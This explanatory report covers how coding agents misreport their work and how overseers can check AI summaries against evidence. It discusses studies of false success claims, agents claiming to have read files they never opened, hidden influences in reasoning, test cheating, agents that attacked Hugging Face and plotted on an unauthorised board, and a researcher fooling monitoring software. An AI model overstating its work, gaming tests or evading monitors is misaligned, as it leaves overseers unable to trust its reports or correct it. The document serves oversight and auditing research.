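*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reliable estimate. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. The true share could be higher, because they could not settle every claim.

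They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another described a new fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. In cases like these, the overseer has to confirm both that the test or health check took place and that it checked the right thing.

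After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user. The agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running commands, though the median was 5.6 minutes.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a separate model could find the unsupported claims. Their FaithDetector, built on GPT-6 Astra, receives the report and the earlier record of the work, with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. They compared it with the same model whose only instruction was a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The table also includes the adjudicator from the earlier study.

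| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | A flag multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator in the September study | 41% | 19% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, short request | 60% | 4% | 14 |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% | 39 |

The adjudicator judged harder claims, since simple matching had already failed on all of them. The researchers also warn that their own annotations could share FaithDetector's errors, which may make its results look somewhat better than they are. Even so, the difference between the last two rows shows how much detailed instructions and a set procedure can improve the same model's results.

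Like any claim check, FaithDetector can't find what a report leaves out.

### What developers notice

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' complaints to find misreports instead of checking every report. In 20,574 real sessions, they found 16,118 exchanges in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these exchanges, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. At most about 18% of the sessions therefore included such a complaint.

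Reports in the other 82% may also have been inaccurate. A developer who believed a false claim had no reason to object, and one who noticed it might have fixed the code without writing anything. About 90% of the recorded problems did little lasting harm, only creating extra work for the developer or reducing their trust. But when the conversation showed how a problem was resolved, the developer had nearly always had to step in.

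Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but the share about misreporting grew. One reason may be that agents improved faster at coding than at describing their work. The growing use of agents that run from the command line may also have contributed, because misreporting made up a larger share of complaints about them than about agents built into code editors. The increase in misreporting's share was not statistically significant within either group.

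The three field studies share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. All three used SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had already labelled.

### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

Records of real work often don't settle whether a claim was true. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem in OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks in which they could check exactly what each agent had seen. The agents audited a billing service for security risks, reviewed a company's computing infrastructure, decided whether payment software was ready for release, checked a collection of mathematical proofs, and planned work from a software team's backlog. Each task had 100 to 519 files, few enough for each main model to fit them all in its input at once. The instructions asked the agent to describe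 how it had scoped its review.

The researchers tested twelve models, eight of them in their developers' own coding products, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of those runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

The standard for opening a file was lenient: a file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the results of a search or command run by the agent or by an agent working for it. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and told the user that it had read every proof. This run still counted as complete. In 18% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. Under a stricter standard, more reviews would have counted as incomplete and more claims as false.

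For the incomplete runs, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of files it had opened. In 80.4% of these runs, the report was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task to measure whether the missing work mattered.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
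|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs, reported reading all of them in full, and found none of the three errors. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software, but it had compiled 85 of them without opening them.

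Setting aside the 152 reports that admitted a gap would leave an overseer with 988, of which only 366 (37%) came from runs that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were especially hard to find. But their users knew the review was unfinished.

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates are high, but the researchers chose long tasks with scattered evidence because shorter ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Newer models may do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

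### Why an admission is easier to believe

An overseer can usually give more weight to an admission of failure than to a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed the work was finished, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or unfinished work. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program worked on two test cases, but it had never run that version.

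With only 21 admissions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. The pattern makes sense, though, if agents' errors tend to make their work look better. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply similar reasoning in a hearsay exception for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would not make them without believing them.

An admission may still be incomplete, so reviewers can best use it to decide where to look. One OverclaimBench agent said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it identified the largest group it had left unread. A reviewer could have started with that group.

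### When one agent passes on another's claims

Agents often divide a large task among helper agents and then write the final report themselves. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using helpers by requiring them in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600, with the same five tasks and six of the models.

| | Helpers forbidden | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
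| Misleading reports, as a share of those reviews | 81% | 94% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

Helpers made the reviews more thorough, which reduced the total number of misleading reports. But when a gap remained, the main agent was less likely to disclose it. The experiment doesn't show why. A main agent may not know which files its helpers skipped, or the reviews that were still incomplete may have been the hardest to report accurately.

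A main agent that doesn't check its helpers' work can also turn their mistakes into its own confident statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of a draft of the card, written by another model, Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had access to internal discussions and pointed out a gap in the draft: internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on helpers' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to study settings with several agents in future. The review raises the concern but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

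The risk of an unsupported claim grows with the number of helpers. Suppose that each of five helpers has a 37% chance of making at least one unsupported claim, the rate that Yang and colleagues found for coding reports. If their errors were independent and the main agent repeated everything they wrote, 90% of its reports would contain an unsupported claim. Checking some of the claims would lower that rate only if the main agent looked at the files or command results, because asking a helper whether it was sure would produce another self-report.

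The overseer needs to know where each claim in an agent's report came from. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 listed which parts of the infrastructure it had read itself and which it had given to a helper, so a reader can judge the two separately.

### Influences that appear only in the reasoning

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the final answers of 12 open-weight models with the reasoning they wrote beforehand. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

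In 55.4% of those cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Some of this has causes other than concealment. Many of the answers were a single letter, which left no room to mention a hint. The study also searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

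Cases where a model invented a different justification are more troubling. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 followed the hint but gave the user a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Anthropic found similar behaviour in Opus 5 during training. On a cube-folding puzzle, the model guessed B in its reasoning because that seemed to be the usual answer, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent. In monitoring of the model's internal use, cases of this kind at least as serious as the company's example appeared in fewer than 0.01% of responses.

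An overseer who can read an agent's reasoning should do so, but the agent wrote that text and may have left out whatever influenced its answer. The reasoning can also be wrong about the facts, as with the Anthropic agent that insisted the real internet was a simulation. The overseer therefore still needs the log to find out what the agent did.

### How to weigh the field studies against the built tests

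The 37% that Yang and colleagues found is more useful than the 80.4% from OverclaimBench for estimating how often ordinary reports contain unsupported claims. It comes from tasks that developers chose for their own purposes and covers all the reports in the sample, whereas the 80.4% covers only reviews that were already incomplete. But the 37% is specific to developers who agreed to make their sessions public and to the models they used at the time. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed date from January to April 2026, before today's leading models were released.

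OverclaimBench is better evidence of what agents do on long, tedious jobs, because the researchers knew exactly which files the agent had opened and where the defects were. It is therefore more relevant to audits and safety reviews than to quick bug fixes. Neither kind of study shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone.

### What carries over to a separate evaluator

The evaluator in the running example reports on another agent's work, so it has no obvious reason to make that work look good. This should help, because Khullar and colleagues found models more lenient towards actions in their own earlier turns. But an evaluator with nothing to gain can still be too trusting. The adjudicator that accepted 37 unsupported claims hadn't done the work it was judging either.

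The evaluator also has to report on its own reading. The agents in OverclaimBench were reviewing other people's files, much as the company's evaluator reviews other agents' transcripts, and they still exaggerated how much they had read. The head of safety shouldn't accept "I reviewed the full transcript" as proof. If the company's software puts the whole transcript into the evaluator's input, the company knows the evaluator received it. If the evaluator instead searches the transcript with tools, the company should log which parts it opens. Even then, the evaluator may overlook something. OverclaimBench agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in their results, compared with 2% when some or all of those lines had not.

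Any author is under pressure to be brief, so a short report by a separate evaluator will also leave out most of what happened. The company can reduce the harm by specifying which actions the report must include, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

The agent's self-report is still useful as a list of claims for the evaluator to test. For each claim of success, the evaluator should find the action that verified it and check that the action involved the right file, version or account. A script can then list every payment, deletion and message to an outsider in the log that the self-report doesn't mention. In the run where the agent paid three invoices and emailed the supplier list to an outsider, checking the claims would confirm the payments, and the script would find the email.

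## Where summaries already stand in for the evidence

Lawyers, police forces and AI evaluators already act on summaries of evidence they haven't read in full. How easily anyone can later detect a bad summary depends largely on whether the original still exists and someone other than the summariser can open it.

### Lawyers who test a tool on some of the documents

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers may have to review thousands of contracts for terms such as a customer's right to cancel if the business changes hands. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, considered how far a lawyer may rely on AI for such work. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

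The ABA starts from a lawyer's duty to be competent. AI tools make mistakes, so lawyers must check the output, but how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset by reading those documents and found the summaries accurate.

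A lawyer who reads the documents in the subset can find omissions as well as false statements, but the remaining documents may differ from the ones tested. Suppose that in 100 of 2,000 contracts, a later amendment changed the right to cancel. The tool summarises 99% of the ordinary contracts correctly, but only 40% of the amended ones. A lawyer who tests it on 50 ordinary contracts has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, yet the tool will get about 60 of the amended contracts wrong. If the lawyer instead tested a random sample of 50 from the whole set, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 87%.

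The test in the ABA's example also comes before the work the lawyer relies on. The supplier may have updated the tool since then, or the lawyer may now be interested in a different clause. External auditors have a stricter rule, since they must reperform part of the work they intend to use. A lawyer could do the same by testing the tool on a subset of the current contracts.

If a summary turns out to be wrong, the contract is usually still in the client's files, and the other party normally has a copy too.

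### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some police officers use software, such as Axon's Draft One, to write the first version of their reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) explains that the software generates a draft from the audio of an officer's body camera, and that the officer must review and finalise it. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges may then rely on the finished report without watching the recording.

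A draft based on audio will leave out anything the camera recorded but nobody mentioned, such as a man dropping a bag, unless the officer adds it. Background noise can also introduce false events. Police in Heber City, Utah, told the TV station FOX 13 that one AI-written report had an officer turning into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby. Any officer would catch that error, but a threat attributed to the wrong person is much easier to miss.

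*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at one American police department. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took to write a report, although supporters of these tools expect them to save time. The trial measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Checking that would require comparing them with the recordings, as Milne and colleagues did with witness statements written by British officers.

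Critics have focused on the missing drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the technology hides which parts of a report the AI wrote. If a report contains a false statement and the draft no longer exists, an officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether the AI wrote it.

California's SB 524 addresses this problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Every page of a report that an officer drafted with AI must name the program and disclose its use, as LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists further duties: the officer must sign to confirm the report is accurate, and the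 police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The law also specifies that the draft is not the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a defence lawyer to present every correction as a contradiction.

With both versions, a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. But if the software invented a threat and the officer left it in, both versions will include it, and only the recording will reveal the error. SB 524 makes the right recording easier to identify, but other rules determine how long the police keep it. The officer's signature adds limited assurance, as the signed British witness statements showed.

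The company in the running example could adopt a similar rule. If an employee edits the evaluator's reports before they reach the head of safety, the company should keep the unedited versions as well as the transcripts.

### What METR accepted on OpenAI's word

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that assesses whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2025 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release by giving it software tasks and using AI to review its written reasoning. A model could underperform on purpose, and its reasoning might not show this if it had learned in training to hide such plans. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

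Readers of the public report couldn't assess those answers themselves. Lucas Sato of METR said that the report left out the checklist's specific wording, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances when it evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

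The raw evidence for some of these statements would be hard to give to an outsider. To confirm that training never rewarded concealment, METR might need the training code, the data, the logs and interviews with the people who ran it. The assurances supported five key assumptions. If each assumption independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all five were correct would be about 77%. The same company supplied all the assurances, so one careless or dishonest process could also make several of them wrong. A false assumption wouldn't necessarily overturn METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk, because the model's test results also fitted the trend from earlier models.

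METR obtained deeper access in 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risks in February and March. *Progress Report March* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A written assurance that Anthropic monitored its agents would not have revealed this weakness. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and planning. Even with this access, METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

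To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model without some of its safeguards, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. This made the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, very hard to estimate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

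METR considered none of its estimates robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So METR depended on the developer for part of its conclusion about the model's capabilities, even though it had more direct evidence of how the model behaved. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

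METR also reviews developers' risk reports. METR (2026) had non-public material as well as the report when it examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models could automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a survey on how people used the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) the unredacted text of an earlier report on sabotage, so METR could examine what the public version left out.

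METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes to analyse developers' internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. That would replace one of the main assurances from 2025 with an outside investigation. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies provide the access and computing credits it needs.

### Levels of assurance for AI audits

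Readers of an evaluation need to know how much of it relies on the developer's own claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, some internal information and the company's statements | Any intentional concealment |
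| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mainly direct evidence, including internal documents, interviews and repeated company tests | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading checks |

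The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for current evaluations. An AAL-1 auditor accepts the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, a form of reperformance. This could expose careless testing or a report that includes only favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative, which is also the weak point in the ABA's example, and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

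Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. Outside evaluators then worked mostly with public access, and rarely if ever received training data or even basic documents about training. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so their employers could benefit from more demand for audits.

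METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems closest to AAL-1 because it relied on unverified assurances. Some of METR's 2026 work has features of AAL-2, such as information about past incidents and direct tests of a company's safeguards.

Auditors with greater access still won't always read the originals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This might give auditors information they couldn't otherwise get, but they would depend on another summariser, probably running on the company's own computers. They could test it on less sensitive documents that they can read in full, but it might perform differently on the secret ones.

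### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Even full transcripts may be too long for investigators to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A METR review found that about 700 agents had attacked the company directly, although people had believed that only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

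*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found about 1,300 transcripts, with as much text as 10,000 novels, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At six hours per novel, three people reading eight hours a day would have finished about 24 novels in that time, or about a quarter of 1% of the transcripts. The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI paid for.

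Some of the AI analysts adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had received what METR summarised as "approval from the board", meaning the unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting.

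Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake about the supposed simulation, but in this case a second AI analyst made the account less accurate. The original messages would have shown what kind of board had given its approval, but someone with only the two analyses would have had little reason to ask. An investigation like this one could limit such errors by having a person read the messages behind each claimed approval.

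### Conversations that staff don't read

Anthropic uses summaries in its Clio system to study general patterns in how people use its Claude models without having staff read users' private conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Clio*. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups that contain too few users. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work.

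To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify common topics, although real conversations may be harder to classify. It doesn't show that Clio can find a rare event. Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, so a single user's unusual request could disappear.

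### Who can open the original

| Summary | What survives | Who can open it, besides the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries of contracts | The contracts | The lawyer, the client and usually the other party |
| AI-drafted police reports in California | The first draft, and the recording if other rules require it | Potentially supervisors, auditors, defence lawyers and judges |
| OpenAI's assurances to METR in 2025 | Whatever training records OpenAI keeps | Nobody outside OpenAI, unless it agrees |
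| AI analyses of the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts and messages at OpenAI | The outside investigators, during their visits |
| Clio's descriptions of conversations | Conversations that Anthropic has not yet deleted | The users, for their own conversations, and a few authorised staff |

In the first two cases, the person with the most reason to look for an error can often check the original. A defendant knows what happened during the arrest and can ask for the recording. The other party to a contract will probably object if someone misstates its terms. In the AI cases, those most affected by a mistake, such as the public or Hugging Face, mostly depend on the developer choosing to give someone else access.

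The head of safety in the running example is in a position like the lawyer's, because the company holds all 10,000 transcripts. If the company's customers receive only a statement that the agent is safe, they are closer to METR's position in 2025. The company could give an outside reviewer access to the transcripts and let the reviewer choose which ones to read.

That access is useful only while the transcripts exist. If the company deletes them after 90 days but keeps the evaluator's reports for years, a customer who discovers a suspicious payment in the fifth month will find a report marked "clean" and no way to check it.

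## How many summaries to check against the evidence

The head of safety can't tell from a report alone whether it is right, so someone has to read a sample of the transcripts behind the reports. External auditors similarly redo part of the internal auditors' work, but their standards leave the number of items to judgment. An overseer can calculate how many reports to check after deciding what error rate would be tolerable and how confident to be that the true rate is lower. Checks may also discourage an evaluator from slanting its reports, but the calculation doesn't include that effect.

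The simplest plan is to check *n* randomly chosen reports and rely on the rest only if all *n* are right. If a share *p* of all reports are wrong, each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding no error, so *n* checks find none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseer wants that probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable error rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the overseer needs 299 checks. If all 299 reports are right, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This means an evaluator with an error rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of getting all 299 right.

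ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. If *n* checks find no errors, the upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

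*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that these limits are pessimistic and that combining them gives an even more pessimistic result. For example, an overseer who checks 300 transcripts for five kinds of misconduct and finds none gets a limit of 1% for each kind. Adding the limits gives 5%, but the same 300 transcripts also give a limit of 1% for all five kinds together.

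### How a useless evaluator can pass

An error rate below 1% is weak evidence that an evaluator reliably catches bad runs, because only 1% of runs in the running example are bad. An evaluator that called every run clean without reading anything would be wrong about only those 100 runs. Checking 100 of its summaries at random would turn up no errors 37% of the time, and checking 300 would turn up none 5% of the time.

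Overall accuracy is just as misleading. The useless evaluator judges 99% of runs correctly, while the company's evaluator, with 20 misses and 198 false alarms, judges 97.8% correctly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out that an AI judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it is poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

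The company should therefore check flags and "clean" reports separately. It already reads all 278 flagged transcripts, so it finds the false alarms. The 20 misses are among the 9,722 "clean" reports, a rate of 0.21%. A random sample of 299 "clean" reports would contain no misses 54% of the time.

If there are *M* misses among *N* reports, the number of checks that gives a 95% probability of finding at least one is about:

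*N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*M*))

With 20 misses among 9,722 reports, this is about 1,350 transcripts. Checking them at $150 each would cost just over $200,000. On average, the checks would uncover fewer than three bad runs and prevent about $56,000 in losses, so the main reason to do them would be to learn how good the evaluator is.

The people checking can miss things too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when calculating how many transcripts someone must read to rule out a given rate of violations. It replaces *p* in the formula with *ps*, where *s* is the share of violations the reader catches. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 transcripts with a perfect reader, but 119 with one who catches half the violations. If the company's readers caught 80% of the evaluator's misses, they would need about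 1,690 checks instead of 1,350.

The probability that the evaluator is good depends partly on what the overseer knew before the checks, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% probability, though people often confuse the two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using this prior knowledge when no errors have been observed. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that 0.21% or 1% of "clean" reports are wrong. After 299 checks that find no errors, the probability of the lower rate is 92%. If earlier tests had already made the lower rate 90% likely, only 100 such checks would raise its probability to 95%.

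### Why no fixed percentage is right

An overseer doesn't need a hundred times as many checks for a million reports as for 10,000, though a company might adopt a rule such as "check 3% of reports", which would require 30,000 checks instead of 300. If 0.21% of a million "clean" reports were wrong, 1,455 checks would give a 95% probability of finding at least one of the wrong ones, only about 100 more checks than for 9,722 reports. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, notes that the number of items in a set has virtually no effect on sample size unless the set is very small. In a small set, the overseer may have to check most of the reports. If two of 1,000 reports are wrong, finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 776 checks.

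How many checks the overseer needs depends on how rare the harm is and how much of it the overseer can tolerate. In the running example, a missed case costs $20,000, so reading a "clean" transcript is worth $150 only if the chance that it contains misconduct is above 0.75%. The company can therefore tolerate a miss rate of up to 0.75% among "clean" reports, and 398 checks without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If a missed case cost $200,000, the tolerable rate would be 0.075% and the company would need 3,993 checks.

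Random checks become impractical when harms are very rare. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found serious incidents in about one run in 23,500. Showing with 95% confidence that an evaluator misses an incident in fewer than one run in 23,500 would take about 70,000 random checks without a miss.

### Checking in both directions

The overseer must also decide whether to start each check from the summary or from the evidence. In *vouching*, auditors start with an entry in the accounts and look for a document that supports it, such as the delivery note for a recorded sale. This can reveal a sale that never happened. In *tracing*, they start with the document and look for the entry, which can reveal a sale that nobody recorded.

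For an evaluator's ledger, vouching corresponds to a claim check, which can expose a fabrication. Tracing corresponds to a coverage check, which can expose an omission.

An auditor who wants to find omissions has to sample from a source that contains the missing items. The PCAOB gives the example of using shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. Open Exam Prep's *Audit Sampling Risk and Sample Design*, a study guide, suggests open purchase orders and suppliers' statements for finding unrecorded debts. If an agent's transcript might be incomplete, the company should sample from a record the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server's record of sent messages or the bank's record of payments.

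Auditors can sometimes save work by testing each account for only one kind of error. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, so a mistake in one usually affects another. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office helps write for audits of federal agencies, allows an auditor to test assets and expenses for entries that should not be there, and liabilities, equity and revenue for missing ones. Each test also provides evidence about the related accounts. Entries in an AI summary are not connected in this way. A correct entry about a payment is no evidence that the summary includes every email, so the overseer has to check for both kinds of error.

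Tracing also works better when it starts from the type of event that matters. In the earlier example of ledger errors, 50 of the 100,000 facts were emails to outside addresses. A random sample of 299 facts would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. A script could list all 50, and a person could look each one up in the ledgers in an afternoon.

### Elusion tests in document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to give the other side in a lawsuit every relevant document. Software or search terms sort the documents, and nobody reads most of those that seem irrelevant. To find out what the sorting missed, lawyers use an *elusion test*. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in electronic evidence, defines this as a random sample of all the documents that the lawyers don't plan to hand over or review. The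 law firm Sidley describes a patent case about fans worn around the neck, in which the parties fought over missing emails. A court-appointed expert worked with them on an order that made the plaintiff redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

The company's "clean" reports are like the lawyers' discarded documents. Suppose the head of safety has someone read 1,500 of the 9,722 transcripts, and three turn out to be bad. The *elusion rate* is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which suggests about 19 misses in total. With so few misses in the sample, the 95% range is wide, from about 4 to 57. Since the company has also confirmed 80 bad runs among the flags, the estimate of the evaluator's sensitivity is:

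80 / (80 + 19) = 81%

The 95% range for the sensitivity is about 58% to 95%.

A low elusion rate alone doesn't show that an evaluator is good. If only 25 of the 10,000 runs had been bad and the evaluator had caught five, it would again have missed 20. Its elusion rate would still be about 0.2%, but its sensitivity would be 20%. For this reason, Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the instructions for a widely used review program, recommends sampling from all the documents if the user is unsure which test to choose. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also warns that sampling only the discarded documents can make a search seem more complete than it was.

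Many lawyers choose a sample size by habit. According to an article published by JD Supra, they often use 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 to 5 percentage points, whatever the documents are like. A margin of five points requires at most 385 documents, but that margin is too wide to be useful when the rate being estimated is 0.2%. About 45% of the time, a sample of 385 "clean" reports would contain none of the 20 misses.

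### Reading more where the risk is higher

The company can check more efficiently by reading more of the transcripts that are likely to contain misses. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't accept sampling risk. It suggests dividing the rest into groups of similar items to reduce the sample size, which is called *stratified sampling*.

Suppose a script finds 1,000 "clean" runs in which the agent deleted files or sent something outside the company, and these contain 16 of the 20 misses. Checking about 170 of these runs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 1,350 across all the "clean" reports.

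To estimate the total number of misses, the company must also sample the other 8,722 reports and give each group its proper weight:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (reports in group × misses found / reports checked)

If the company checks 250 reports in each group, each miss it finds counts as four in the risky group and about 35 in the other. If it finds four misses in the risky group and none in the other, it would estimate 16 misses in total. One miss in the other group would raise the estimate to about 51, so the company shouldn't treat the estimate as exact.

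Ignoring the weights can make an evaluator look much better than it is. Mohl and colleagues tested AI scanners that search agents' transcripts for flaws in the agents' tests, such as access to the answers. People checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. In the checked sample, GPT-5.4 caught 52 (84%) of the 62 transcripts in which the answers were available. Weighting lowered its estimated sensitivity to 70%.

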